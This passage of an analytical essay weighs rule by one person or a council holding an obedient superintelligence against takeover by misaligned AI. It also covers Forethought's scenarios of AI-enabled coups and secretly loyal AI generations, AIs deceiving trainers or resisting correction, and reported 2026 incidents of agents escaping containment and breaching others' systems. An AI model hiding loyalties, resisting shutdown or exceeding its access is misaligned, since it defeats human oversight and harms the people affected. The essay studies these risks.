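One reader replied that Herd was in effect claiming that real dictatorship has never been tried. The reader said that powerful people have usually hurt others for profit or pleasure rather than out of sadism, but that this is what ordinary evil consists of, and that a decent person doesn't steal a weaker person's purse even when he could. Herd answered that his scenario removes the profit motive, and that having more empathy than sadism is enough for a future that is good on average.

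His answer works better for harm done for profit than for harm done for pleasure. Someone who cares about a stranger's welfare a hundredth as much as his own will accept harm to the stranger up to a hundred times as large as his own enjoyment. Wealth doesn't change that ratio, so it helps only if the AI can offer him a harmless alternative that he enjoys as much. That is plausible for most pleasures, but not for the pleasure of dominating a real person.

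### Five kinds of ruler

Lock-in happens when an early choice becomes impossible to reverse. Past tyrannies were rarely permanent, because the tyrant eventually died or lost a war. If a ruler's AI can keep him alive and suppress any revolt, only he, his AI and any critics he tolerates could correct his mistakes. How much that matters depends on what kind of ruler he is.

| Ruler | What he does | What could correct him | Does it become permanent? |
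|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Tells the AI to improve everyone's life, and lets people criticise him | Criticism, and his own wish to do better | Only if he binds himself or hands over power |
| Eccentric | Provides for people but arranges the world around a private taste | Boredom, ridicule or curiosity | Usually not, unless he destroys something irreplaceable |
| Neglectful | Pursues his own projects and overlooks whoever is in the way | An AI that raises the subject without being asked | Often, because nothing prompts him to look |
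| Ideological | Remakes people to fit a doctrine | Contrary evidence, if he allows it | Probably, once he has changed people's minds |
| Cruel | Keeps people alive in order to hurt them | Almost nothing | Probably, for as long as he has power |

Herd expects most rulers to be benevolent, with some eccentricity. He jokes that everyone might have to celebrate a weekly holiday named after the ruler, for a decade or a millennium. But eccentric wishes can also be deadly, as in Herd's examples of a ruler who wants an empty universe so that he can be alone and one who wants unmodified humans to compete brutally with each other forever.

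Benevolence is in one respect the least stable of the five, because the ruler has to keep choosing it. If he had a 1 percent chance of turning against his subjects each century, he would have a 37 percent chance of never doing so in 10,000 years. He could protect his subjects by giving up power, but a kind ruler might refuse for fear that his successors would be worse.

A ruler could neglect others without any ill will. Herd worries that a basically good ruler might fail to recognise that some AI systems have feelings, and never correct the mistake. He points out that this ruler, unlike a slaveholder, would gain nothing by being wrong. That is true only if machines without feelings could do the same work equally well. A ruler who created the new favourites that cousin_it imagines might also forget about people.

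An ideological ruler is the hardest case for Herd's argument, because he can have net goodwill and be very generous. He may believe he is saving the people he alters. Once the alteration is complete, they may thank him for it, so even a ruler willing to listen carefully to critics would find none.

### Which request comes first

Herd's long-run hopes depend on the ruler eventually asking his AI to help him become wiser. If he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of asking on any given day, as considered earlier, he would be 97 percent likely to ask within a century, provided no irreversible mistake came first.

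How much that proviso matters depends on how likely the good request is compared with an irreversible bad one. If their daily chances are g and b, the good request comes first with probability g/(g + b), which is only 25 percent if b is three times g. Living forever doesn't help him, because on average one or the other happens within about seven years.

Herd can fairly object that b should be small. He says people don't usually prevent themselves from changing their minds later, and an honest adviser would warn them against it. The reader who raised the problem thinks ordinary people are no more likely to ask for wisdom than for some strange change to their minds. Nobody has evidence about either number, and b also includes irreversible orders that aren't deliberate vows, such as an order to kill someone or to send out spacecraft that nobody can recall.

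The danger might also fade as the ruler settled in. If b were three times g for ten years and zero after that, he would have a 42 percent chance of making the good request first, up from 25 percent but still less than half. Much of the damage would come in the early years, when Herd himself expects a ruler's grudges and odd preferences to matter most.

A delay could help much more. Suppose the AI made him wait a year before carrying out any irreversible order, and he dropped nine in ten of the ruinous ones in that time. The chance that the good request came first would rise from 25 to 77 percent. But a fully obedient AI would let him cancel the waiting period, so he would have to keep choosing to wait, or the engineers would have to build an AI that sometimes disobeyed him.

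This model assumes that the ruler becomes wise all at once and stays wise. A real ruler might improve gradually, or might ask for advice and improve but still ruin everything a century later.

### One ruler or seven

A council could outvote its worst members. In one of the earlier calculations, selection for power gives a single ruler a 9 percent chance of being malevolent. If each member of a council of seven has the same chance, and their characters are independent, the chance that malevolent members hold a majority is about 0.2 percent. A council would also make fewer irreversible mistakes, because at least four members would have to agree to each one.

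Council members' characters are probably not independent, because people who rise together tend to resemble each other and leaders choose colleagues they like. Suppose one council in ten comes from a ruthless faction in which 60 percent of people are malevolent, and the other nine come from groups in which about 3 percent are. The average member still has a 9 percent chance of being malevolent, but the chance of a malevolent majority rises to about 7 percent, so the council loses most of its advantage over a single ruler.

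The calculation also assumes that the AI obeys only the majority. Even if the seven are independent, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one is malevolent, and that person might try to take sole control. Herd's preference for a small group over one ruler depends on the AI giving the group's members nothing to gain from fighting for control. He thinks it would be much better if the group followed the public's wishes.

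Seven people, most of them decent, might outvote any sadists among them and still share a blind spot. If they all came from one country, they might neglect the citizens of other countries.

### Powerful AI for everyone

Distributing advanced AI widely would avoid relying on any one person's character, but Herd thinks it would be more dangerous than having one ruler. He compares an advanced AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because its owner could use it to build better AI and new kinds of weapons. Whoever struck first might win, so the most vicious owners would have an advantage. Preventing this would require watching every computer and workshop closely, and whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power that distribution was meant to prevent.

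Defence would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose ten people a year tried to use AI to destroy civilisation. If each attempt independently had a 99 percent chance of failing, civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a decade. That would rise to 99 percent if each attempt had a 99.99 percent chance of failing.

cousin_it denies that attempts like these would have a realistic chance. To threaten the whole world is a moving target, he says, because the world's technology improves too. Someone else's AI could design a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons, such as nuclear bombs, would be easier for powerful states to detect. He expects ordinary people to use their AIs for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to power.

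Another reader called this a bet that defence will beat attack for every weapon anyone ever invents. cousin_it conceded that someone might invent a machine in a basement that could hold the world to ransom, but he thinks the danger from overlords is much more certain. He is right that defenders improve too, but a weapon could still spread faster than they can respond. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, accepts that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She thinks people's position would then be extremely precarious, especially if AI began rapidly improving itself. The top companies are now within a few months of one another, but a company that pulled far ahead could overpower everyone who relied on weaker systems.

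Herd and cousin_it disagree less than they seem to. Herd supports wide access to AI that can't take over the world or easily create superweapons, and he thinks open models in the near future might make the transition safer. He also says he would be undecided between one ruler and wide distribution if he weren't worried that some of the many owners would build an AI that obeyed nobody, so his preference for a single ruler rests partly on a technical risk rather than on a view of human nature.

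Both men would prefer neither outcome. cousin_it would rather nobody built powerful AI, or that it followed human morality instead of a particular person's orders. Herd would prefer a pause or slowdown, but doubts the world will manage one. A reader of the debate suggested extending today's arrangement, in which many people use the most advanced AI but a company limits what it will do for them. The public would have more say over the limits, and neither the company nor a head of state could seize the system. This would avoid both a single ruler and unrestricted use by everyone, but somebody would have to enforce the limits on the people who run the computers.

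### Taking power without soldiers

The owner of a superintelligence is unlikely to be a randomly chosen person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers that even dictators now depend on.

The AI could be openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army under pressure from a foreign rival might rush to deploy robots built to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict. The head of state could then order them to do something illegal.

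A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could also tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later, an army might buy robots that passed every test but still obeyed him.

A few people could also have sole access to the most capable AI systems and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into an army's machines. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

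These scenarios are not forecasts, and they assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields. But they make premise 4 look weaker, because someone who came to power this way would have been willing to overthrow a government. Herd grants that good people might hold back from even a bloodless takeover, but he expects them to change their minds once a reliable AI tells them that the alternative is disaster. However, an ambitious person would find that advice easy to believe whether or not it was true, and could order an AI to give it.

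A council might not survive a coup either. Seven conspirators could end up with one ruler without agreeing to it. Forethought warns that a coup leader who at first needed human allies could later replace even the closest of them with AI. He could also use AI to preserve his goals indefinitely.

In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing the report, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) add that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the country with the most advanced AI first. A commenter on the post is even more worried about everyone whom the AI's controllers don't represent. That would be nearly all of humanity if a chief executive controlled the AI, or everyone outside the country if its government did. The commenter cites how little people now care about citizens of starving or war-torn countries, and suggests that only the United Nations might be an acceptable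 owner.

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, have auditors search it for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on his way to power, but thinks that acting early could make the risk very low.

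### Who would give the orders now

Anthropic, a leading AI company, already has something like a council of seven. It filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, and the filing creates five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders will jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Each founder still at the company gets one vote on how to use it. A trust meant to have five independent trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to act through the directors it appoints.

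The founders are not an independent sample, since two of them are siblings and most had worked together at OpenAI. These ties make shared errors more likely, though they are no evidence against the founders' characters. The trust is a real check that a sole ruler would lack. However, shareholder votes decide who runs the company, not whose orders its AI obeys, and people staging a coup of the kind Forethought describes would act without waiting for the board to meet.

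For now, Anthropic also depends on outside investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Because investors can withhold money, they have some leverage even without a majority of votes. They would lose it if AI made the company rich enough to no longer need their money.

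Governments have begun to take a larger role, mostly by asking companies to supervise themselves. In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that Trump called morally binding. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. He also notes that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents accessed websites of two US government bodies. Both debaters assume that AI will be obedient, and this incident is a reminder that its obedience is not yet assured.

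Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". By December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also wanted an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. Forethought recommends audits, among other safeguards, but none of these commitments limits who may give an AI orders.

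Some people want the state to take over AI companies entirely. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. Nationalisation would take power from a few executives, but it could put every leading system under one head of state. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

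Herd thinks the sitting US president will probably decide when to restrict the most dangerous systems, so he suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 presidential election. Voters can at least reject a candidate who seems cruel. But they would be choosing a president for four years, and one who gained sole control of a superintelligence might never have to face another election.

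## Human values compared with alien values

Even if no person is trusted with a superintelligence, what will control it remains an open question. If engineers fail both to make it obedient and to give it human values, it will shape the future according to its own goals. Human values meet the lowest of the three bars for "good enough" if they would lead to a better future than that one.

The usual argument for preferring human values to alien ones is that most people, even vain and selfish ones, enjoy friendship, games, music and being loved. A human ruler who arranged the universe around his own tastes would therefore probably keep some of these. A machine with alien values would have no reason to keep any of them, and if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, it wouldn't produce them by accident either.

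But a universe with nothing of value in it also contains no suffering. If that universe scores zero, a future under a vain ruler probably scores above zero and one under a cruel ruler far below. Human values are better than alien values that would produce an empty universe only if the good futures humans create outweigh the terrible ones.

### Soares's ranking of four futures

In 2022 Soares compared four scenarios for the part of the universe that people could reach, and ranked them from best to worst.

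1. Humans have a superintelligence that reliably does what they would ideally want.
2. Humans never build a superintelligence, and no aliens conquer them.
3. A random alien species takes over, with a superintelligence aligned to its own values.
4. Humans build a superintelligence but fail to align it.

He guesses that the value of the future falls by a large factor at each step. What he calls off-the-cuff odds for the second scenario imply about an 82 percent chance of a future at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations, and about a 1 percent chance of one worse than an empty universe.

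This generous view of human nature depends on Soares's assumption that dissatisfied groups can always leave and found new societies, so one bad government can't ruin everything. A world ruler could stop them from leaving. If groups couldn't leave, Soares sees a big chance that humanity would fall into a bad state and stay there.

Soares expects aliens to do better than a misaligned AI because evolution would have shaped them, as it shaped us. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families and couldn't calculate what each favour was worth to their genes, so they came to care about others widely. They then developed too quickly for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. Some alien species may have had a similar history. A company training an AI rewards whatever makes the system capable soonest, and Soares thinks the resulting goals are much less likely to overlap with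 ours.

He also doubts that a misaligned AI would be conscious. He gives roughly a 90 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent of hundreds of unrelated misaligned superintelligences would be conscious. He thinks consciousness is probably an accident of our evolutionary history that training an AI is unlikely to repeat.

Soares points out that a species with feelings like ours is more likely than a paperclip maker to produce something we would love, but also more likely to produce something we would hate. He guesses that this similarity helps on balance, but admits that humans are his only example.

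### Which machines would make good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, if any, we should be happy to leave the universe to. He called an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90.

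Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves our sympathy with one that would use the universe well. A conscious machine might deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxies with something worthless. People who expect to be proud of their AI descendants tend to picture children, but he thinks corporations are just as accurate a comparison. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through space maximising some strange version of profit.

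His example of an AI that might be a good successor is a simulated civilisation. Engineers would rerun evolution on a computer until intelligent beings appeared, test whether those beings would treat others well, and hand control only to a civilisation that would. He admits that this is a hopeless way to build an AI, but uses it to argue that some machines could be good successors even if nobody had given them human values. He guesses that unaligned AIs would recover about 25 percent of the value lost by failing at alignment, but says that more thought might move this to zero or above 90 percent. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time over decisions they can't undo.

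*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that the AIs people build are unlikely to be as strange as Christiano's corporation. Developers train them largely on human writing, so even an AI with the wrong goals will probably have goals based on human concepts. If it is conscious, its satisfaction may also matter morally. We count it as good when someone's desire for a luxury watch is satisfied, though that desire is not obviously nobler than a machine's desire for a paperclip.

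The essay also questions whether people would do much better, because few want to fill the universe with happy minds, and their most common reason for creating conscious beings is to use them, as they do with farm animals. This is a fair objection to the assumption that an aligned AI would maximise wellbeing.

An AI can understand a human concept without caring about it, much as a con man understands honesty. An AI's own satisfaction would not benefit the eight billion people alive now if the AI killed them. The essay accepts that alignment is clearly valuable for those people, and is neutral about it only from a utilitarian standpoint.

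### The case for preferring the machine

Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person or a small group. He first compares how humans and AIs get their values. Evolution selected for selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, and often for cruelty. Society tries to correct this during a person's life, but it can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can watch an AI far more closely during training, and spend an enormous amount of that training rewarding it for being honest, patient and kind.

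He also thinks people are more likely than an AI with alien goals to do evil deliberately, out of sadism or a desire for revenge. Such an AI would have no grudges, and no developer would try to train it to have any. An AI able to seize power would also have to be extremely competent, so he expects it to avoid the stupid mistakes a human ruler might make with threats or dangerous technologies. He concedes that a human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

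The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that people should eventually give most important decisions to AI, because engineers can in principle build a mind with as much of any virtue as they like. He says Claude, Anthropic's AI model, isn't yet coherent enough to be president, but if it were, he would expect to prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Before any handover, he wants strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming and a record of good decisions where little is at stake, such as in running a company.

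These arguments may rely too much on superficial kindness. Readers of Davidson's essay objected that people, too, talk more kindly than they act, and that a language model dividing money in an experiment has nothing to lose. In List's dictator games, people with real money seemed generous until they had the option to take some, and giving away imaginary money is an even easier test of generosity.

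Trainers reward an AI for seeming kind because they can't directly see whether it is. While they understand everything the AI does, an AI that seems kind almost always is kind. Once it can deceive them, training may reward it for deceiving them successfully. Davidson accepts this risk but hopes that each generation of trustworthy AI can help people supervise the next.

### How the kinder group can turn out worse

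Even if AIs are kinder than people on average, the AI that takes over isn't the average one. Davidson illustrates this problem with a graph of two bell curves. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (spread) of 1, where higher scores mean better values, while AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The AIs' values are better on average but much harder to predict.

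Now suppose that only those with scores below −1 seize power. For a bell curve with mean m and spread s, the average of everything below a threshold t is

m − s × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − m)/s.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. For humans, z is −1 and the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 1.53, so those who seize power average about −1.5. For AIs, z is −0.67 and the ratio is 1.27, so those that seize power average 1 − 3 × 1.27, or about −2.8. Although the AIs are kinder on average, the ones that seize power are much worse than the humans who do. A larger share of AIs also pass the threshold, 25 percent compared with 16 percent of humans.

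The wider spread causes the reversal. If AI values also had a spread of 1, the AIs that seized power would average −1.4, slightly better than the humans. The AIs average worse than the humans once their spread exceeds about 1.24. Much of that spread comes from our ignorance about what training will produce, so tests that revealed an AI's real goals would narrow it. This helps explain why Bentham's Bulldog can trust AI more than the example suggests. He wants to choose an AI because it has passed tests, whereas the AIs that seize power are the ones whose training went wrong.

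The bell curve may also exaggerate how bad the worst AIs would be. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can't do much worse than an empty universe unless making paperclips involves suffering. If an empty universe scores −2 and no AI scores lower, the average for AIs that seize power rises from −2.8 to −1.8, which is close to the human figure.

### Whether seizing power selects for bad values

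Davidson then gives a reason to doubt his own graph. Anyone who judges actions only by their results has a reason to take power, because power helps with nearly any goal, kind or cruel. He thinks people and machines hold back mainly because they respect law, property and other people's freedom, and are willing to cooperate. For an AI, this includes corrigibility, or letting people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that corrigibility training had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values.

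Suppose, in the same example, that the 16 percent of humans and 25 percent of AIs who seize power are those most willing to break rules. If r is the correlation between rule-breaking and bad values, the selected humans average −1.53 × r and the selected AIs average 1 − 3.8 × r.

| Correlation (r) | Humans who seize power | AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
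| 0.44 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the correlation is the same for humans and AIs, the AIs are better whenever it is below about 0.44. The correlation may be higher for humans, because the traits that help someone stage a coup include callousness and a sense of entitlement.

For AIs, the correlation depends on why the corrigibility training failed. Some researchers think an intelligent agent naturally resists correction, in which case an AI could learn kindness and still refuse to be shut down. But if the AI escaped control by learning to fool its trainers, it probably fooled them about its kindness too. Nobody knows which kind of failure is more likely, so we can't use the table to decide which takeover to fear more.

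Readers of Davidson's essay made two further objections. In the first, one reader argued that AI is much more likely than people to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, whereas an AI could kill everyone in pursuit of almost any goal. Another reader answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this, and that Hitler, who needed other people's cooperation, might have killed over 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with machines he liked better. The first reader replied that beyond physical comfort, people mostly want other people's love, respect or fear, and he doubted that machines could satisfy those wants. He added that a future with survivors might still improve, which is right, but is a weaker reassurance if the ruler never dies.

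The other objection is that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare human control with an AI that engineers only just failed to align. Alignment research makes the most difference when engineers only just succeed or only just fail. An AI that they only just failed to align would probably keep some human values, so it may be a less bleak alternative to human control than a typical misaligned AI.

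### When AI agents exceeded their orders

In his essay, published in January 2025 and updated that May, Davidson based his judgment mainly on chat models, which developers had trained to be pleasant in conversation. He already expected later systems to spend far more of their training completing tasks for automatic rewards, which he thought would teach them to plan well, use resources efficiently and dislike falling behind schedule. He thought an AI with those drives might waste much of the future, though he still expected it to keep some concern for people.

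In 2026 leading developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. Some escaped environments meant to contain them, and some broke into other organisations' computers. Published accounts suggest that the agents were mostly trying to do well on a task or a test. Nothing in these accounts resembles sadism or revenge, which fits what Davidson says about motives.

But the incidents weaken the argument from good manners, because they show that a model can be considerate in conversation and still disregard other people's property when that helps it finish a job. Respect for other people's property is one of the values people hoped training had instilled, so it is less reassuring than it sounds to call this a failure of obedience rather than of values, as a defender might.

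It is harder to say whether people would have behaved better. Developers run huge numbers of agents, so a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents break a rule when they have the opportunity. Many of the human leaders in Bendahan's experiment harmed their followers for money. The incidents should still make us less confident that AIs will have better values than people. They also widen the spread in the example, and that spread made the AIs come out worse.

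### How almost-human values could be worse than alien ones

People who work on s-risks raise a different objection to the comparative argument. Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, distinguishes incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a by-product, from agential ones, in which somebody wants to cause harm. An indifferent machine can produce only the incidental kind, because it would kill people for their atoms but have no reason to keep them alive in pain. Human values include hatred, sadism and the belief that some people deserve to suffer forever, any of which could produce the agential kind.

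Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, worries about AIs with a slightly wrong copy of good values, which he calls a near miss. An AI might learn that people want to go on living but not that they want their lives to be pleasant. It might then keep eight billion people alive in agony, whereas an AI designed only to make paperclips would kill them. Reversing the sign of an AI's goal could be worse still. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people liked when a bug reversed the reward. Overnight, the model learned to write the most offensive text it could. A model trained on nonsense would have done less harm because it wouldn't have learned what people disliked.

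Caring about people also gives others something to threaten. Threats to torture humans wouldn't sway an AI that only wants to make paperclips, but they might work on an AI with humane values. Baumann has suggested giving such an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it would hate to lose just as much, so that blackmailers would threaten that instead.

An indifferent superintelligence isn't completely safe either. It might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control them, and it would feel no sympathy that might lead it to look for another way. Tomasik has long worried about suffering in simple programs like these. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could cause more suffering than most tyrants.

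Whether near misses are a reason not to attempt alignment depends on how likely they are. Suppose, for illustration, that serious effort raises the chance of a good future from 5 to 60 percent and the chance of a near miss from 0 to 2 percent, and that every other case produces an indifferent AI whose future is worth zero. The effort is then worthwhile unless a near miss is more than 27.5 times as bad as a good future is good. MacAskill, who counts suffering four to ten times as heavily as happiness, would approve of the effort if the two futures were equally large and intense, but someone who counted suffering a hundred times as heavily would not. People who agree about the risks can therefore still disagree about what to do.

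### What a copy of human kindness might lack

The likelihood of a near miss depends partly on how human kindness works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motivational systems, thinks compassion is more puzzling than callous indifference. A mind that learns from rewards will be as indifferent to a stranger's pain as most people are to whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves, unless something makes that pain matter to it. He thinks circuits that evolved in the older parts of the human brain do this by making it rewarding to think of a friend as happy and unpleasant to think of a friend as suffering. A related drive makes it rewarding to believe that people we respect approve of us, even when they aren't watching.

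Today's language models learned kindness differently, by imitating what people write and then being rewarded by developers for good answers. Byrnes thinks this works fairly well and is the main reason current models behave decently. But he expects rewards for completing tasks to matter more over time, and he thinks a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people at all will probably emerge. Competition would also favour persistent systems that bend rules. An AI developed this way might understand compassion perfectly without feeling it.

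An AI that copied human values could lack some of the motives and feelings behind them. People absorb their culture partly because they want to be like those they admire, whereas a language model absorbs it by predicting text. When people meet a new moral question, they can imagine the situation and notice how they feel about it. A machine without the drives behind those feelings would have only its record of how people felt about older questions, and a superintelligence would face many new ones. Concern for what others think restrains many people who aren't especially compassionate, but a machine might not care what anyone thought of it once nobody could punish it. Social norms wouldn't necessarily restrain it either, because a machine that followed them only for the benefits of cooperation could drop them once it no longer needed anyone.

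Some people think Byrnes puts too much weight on innate drives. They argue that much of morality comes from culture, and that language models already reason sensibly about situations nobody has described to them. This reasoning is some evidence that a machine can extend human morality without sharing human feelings, but none of those situations has involved a machine with power over everyone.

Engineers could try to copy human drives, but they would have to choose which ones. On Byrnes's account, the circuit that makes a friend's pain unpleasant also makes an enemy's pain enjoyable, depending on how the brain has classified the other person. A faithful copy would therefore include spite. Engineers could leave the spite out, but they would have to check that the compassion still worked. If they kept it, the machine's treatment of people would depend on whom it classified as an enemy.
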